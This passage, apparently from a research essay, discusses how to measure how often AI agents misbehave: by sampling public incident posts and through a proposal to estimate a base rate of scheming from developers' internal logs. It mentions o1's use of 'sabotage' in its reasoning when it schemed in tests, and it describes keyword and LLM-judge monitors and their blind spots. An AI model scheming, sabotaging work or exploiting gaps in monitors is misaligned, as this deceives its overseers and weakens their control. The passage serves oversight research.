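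The observatory could fix other parts of the problem itself by having people read a random sample of the posts that the screen rejected, but the sample would have to be large. If reviewers found no incidents in 3,000 rejected posts, the 3.2 million rejected posts could still contain about 3,200. To bound the number missed at 698, they would have to read about 13,800 rejected posts and find no incidents. Checking for missed incidents in a random sample of the posts that scored below 5 would take fewer labels, because that group is much smaller.

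The scorer, its prompt and the search terms also need to stay fixed. Search terms are the hardest to keep fixed because new products have new names. If the observatory adds a product to its list, it should search for that product in earlier months too. If it adopts a better scorer, it should rescore the old posts and publish both series.

None of this would show what share of incidents people post. Researchers could ask a random sample of agent users what problems they had recently and whether they posted about them, but this would miss any incidents the users didn't notice.

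A 2025 proposal would measure a base rate of scheming from developers' own logs instead of public posts. A developer would start with its employees' use of its models and collect at least a million runs over a few weeks. Researchers would first test monitors on about 10,000 of these runs. Some monitors would search for words that suggest scheming, such as "sabotage", which OpenAI's o1 model often used in its reasoning when it schemed in earlier tests. Others would be LLM judges that score each run from 1 to 100. People would then read the most suspicious runs and calculate what fraction of the total involved scheming.

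The author once guessed that scheming-related behaviour occurred in about one ordinary run in a million, then revised this to perhaps one in 10,000 after seeing newer experiments. A million runs would contain about one case under the first guess and 100 under the second, so even this modest project could distinguish between the two guesses if the monitors worked well. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, people would have to read about 1,000 false alarms, which is manageable.

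The proposal covers only covert behaviour, so its rate wouldn't be comparable with the observatory's broader count. It would also let the team stop and try again in a few months if even the worst examples look harmless. That would save time but could be too reassuring, because the monitors may have missed worse cases. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents already resembles the proposal and may also miss worse cases.

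Public posts could help narrow that gap. A developer could find the logged runs behind verified posts about its own products and count how many its monitors flag. The result would probably overstate the monitors' sensitivity, because it would cover only incidents that users noticed. But a monitor that missed many of them would clearly be unfit to measure a base rate.
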